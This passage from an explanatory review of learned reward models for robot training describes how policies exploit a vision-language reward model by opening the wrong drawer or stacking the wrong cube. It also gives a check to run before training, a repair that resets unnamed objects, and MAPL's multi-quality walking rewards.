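Robometer seems to have recognised that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores for opening the middle one.

### Which behaviour grows during training

*CriticHack* explains these results with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result multiplies the initial probability of each episode by

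$$e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$$

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With β = 0.5, for example, an episode with a reward of 0.6 gains a factor of e^{0.4/0.5} = 2.2 over one with a reward of 0.2.

A large β keeps the policy close to its initial behaviour, which the paper calls weak optimisation. The exponential is then nearly a straight line, and the share of episodes with a given outcome becomes approximately

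$$\text{new share} \approx \text{old share} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{outcome's mean reward} - \text{overall mean reward}}{\beta}\right)$$

An outcome therefore grows if its mean reward is above the overall mean. On the drawer task, Robometer's mean scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. The mean for other failures must therefore have been about 0.18. With β = 2, chosen here for illustration, the formula gives:

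| Outcome | Initial share | Mean reward minus 0.32 | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | +0.32 | 20.0% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | +0.29 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | −0.14 | 63.9% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both replace other failures, even though successes score higher. In runs that started from a different policy, 302 of the other failures turned into successes and 189 into wrong-drawer failures. The formula mainly predicts the direction of change, because training a whole neural network can also produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

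As optimisation gets stronger, the highest scores matter more than the mean scores. In a simpler version of the drawer experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sources of random variation. Under the strongest optimisation, it settled on the highest-scoring choices, wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and the success rate fell.

The researchers tested the rule on a second task before training the policy. The arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby. The initial policy chose between the cubes by their position, so stacking the wrong cube mostly replaced stacking the right one. The relevant comparison was therefore between those two outcomes, not between either one and the overall mean.

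In one of three arrangements, Robometer gave wrong stacks a mean score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The rule therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% to 69% of episodes. In the other two arrangements, the rule predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0%.

### A check before training, and a repair

Because the rule uses only the initial policy's behaviour, a designer can apply it before training:

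1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the episodes with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the behaviour they could replace.

The check took 120 to 512 episodes in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the bad outcome first. It also can't measure a failure that the initial policy never produces.

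The repair removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each episode, the program copies the final state of the simulation, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders new images for Robometer to score. An opened upper drawer appears in its original position, so it no longer looks like progress. On the drawer task, this reduced the mean score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27.

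Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, close to the results for true completion. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking arrangement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%.

The repair needs no human labels, but training requires a simulator that can reset individual objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. Weaker optimisation slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures but did not stop it.

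### Walking and several qualities at once

*MAPL* collects separate preferences on several qualities of a walk from a language model, GPT-5-mini. The model receives the robot's movement as lists of numbers taken at regular intervals, not as video, and decides which of two movements is better on each quality.

The program trains a reward model with a separate score for speed, stability and smoothness, then adds the three with weights chosen by the researchers. On flat ground, the formula is

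$$\sigma = 1.5\,\sigma_{\text{speed}} + 1.0\,\sigma_{\text{stability}} + 0.1\,\sigma_{\text{smoothness}}$$

and the reward at each step is the change in the total:

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

If the total rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the reward is 0.3. Comparisons can't determine a constant added to every score, but taking the difference cancels it.

The researchers checked the language model's answers on 100 pairs of movements against a reward written by an expert:

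| Method of asking | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall judgment | 63% | – | – | – |
| One prompt for three judgments | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, repeated, with a majority vote (MAPL) | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |
| LAPP's prompt for an overall judgment | 68% | – | – | – |

A simulated four-legged robot trained with MAPL's reward followed speed commands at least as well as one trained with the expert's reward on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. The researchers didn't have to write a formula for each terrain, though they did increase the weight on smoothness for stairs and obstacles.

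LAPP, an earlier method, also learns a reward from a language model's comparisons, but it normally adds that reward to a hand-written one. *MAPL* tested LAPP without the hand-written reward, and the robot failed to learn a useful walk. This shows how much LAPP depended on the hand-written reward, but the test didn't use LAPP as its designers intended.

Kadokawa and colleagues present DAPPER as a way to learn from people, although *MAPL* describes it as another method based on a vision-language model. The policy's reward gives a weight of 0.4 to the learned preference and 0.6 to how easily an evaluator could choose between new and earlier behaviour. With a simulated evaluator, DAPPER needed fewer answers than previous methods and was the only one to learn consistently as the choices became harder. Its small test with human evaluators concerned posture and did not cover their preferences between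 ways of walking.

### From task success to style

MAPL's accuracy figures measure agreement with an expert's formula, so they can't show whether the language model's judgments match people's taste in walking. Under the stability prompt, small changes in body height should noticeably count against a movement, so a bouncy walk would score badly even if the user wanted the robot to look playful.

The models trained on robot video have a different limitation. *RoboReward*'s scoring guide concerns only the final state, so a smooth movement and a jerky one should get the same score if both finish the task. Robometer's training treats every expert demonstration as a complete success, however graceful it is. Robometer also receives only eight frames at a time. These would be about 0.2 seconds apart in a 1.5-second clip, which might be enough to show a stride, but more than a second apart in an 8-second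 episode, which could miss whole steps.

The rule in *CriticHack* should also apply to style, because it holds for any reward and any way of grouping behaviour. Suppose a model scores a graceful walk 0.8, a fast shuffle 0.6 and early stumbling 0.2. If most attempts are stumbles, the walk and the shuffle both score above the average, so weak optimisation will make both more common. A designer could check for this by having people label the early gaits. The repair wouldn't help, because the fault is in the robot's own movement and there is no other object to put back.

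In a small experiment by Clark and colleagues, users were happier with a walk when they had ranked a language model's suggestions than when the model chose alone. No model judged video in that experiment, but the result suggests it is useful to have the model propose plausible movements and people choose among them.
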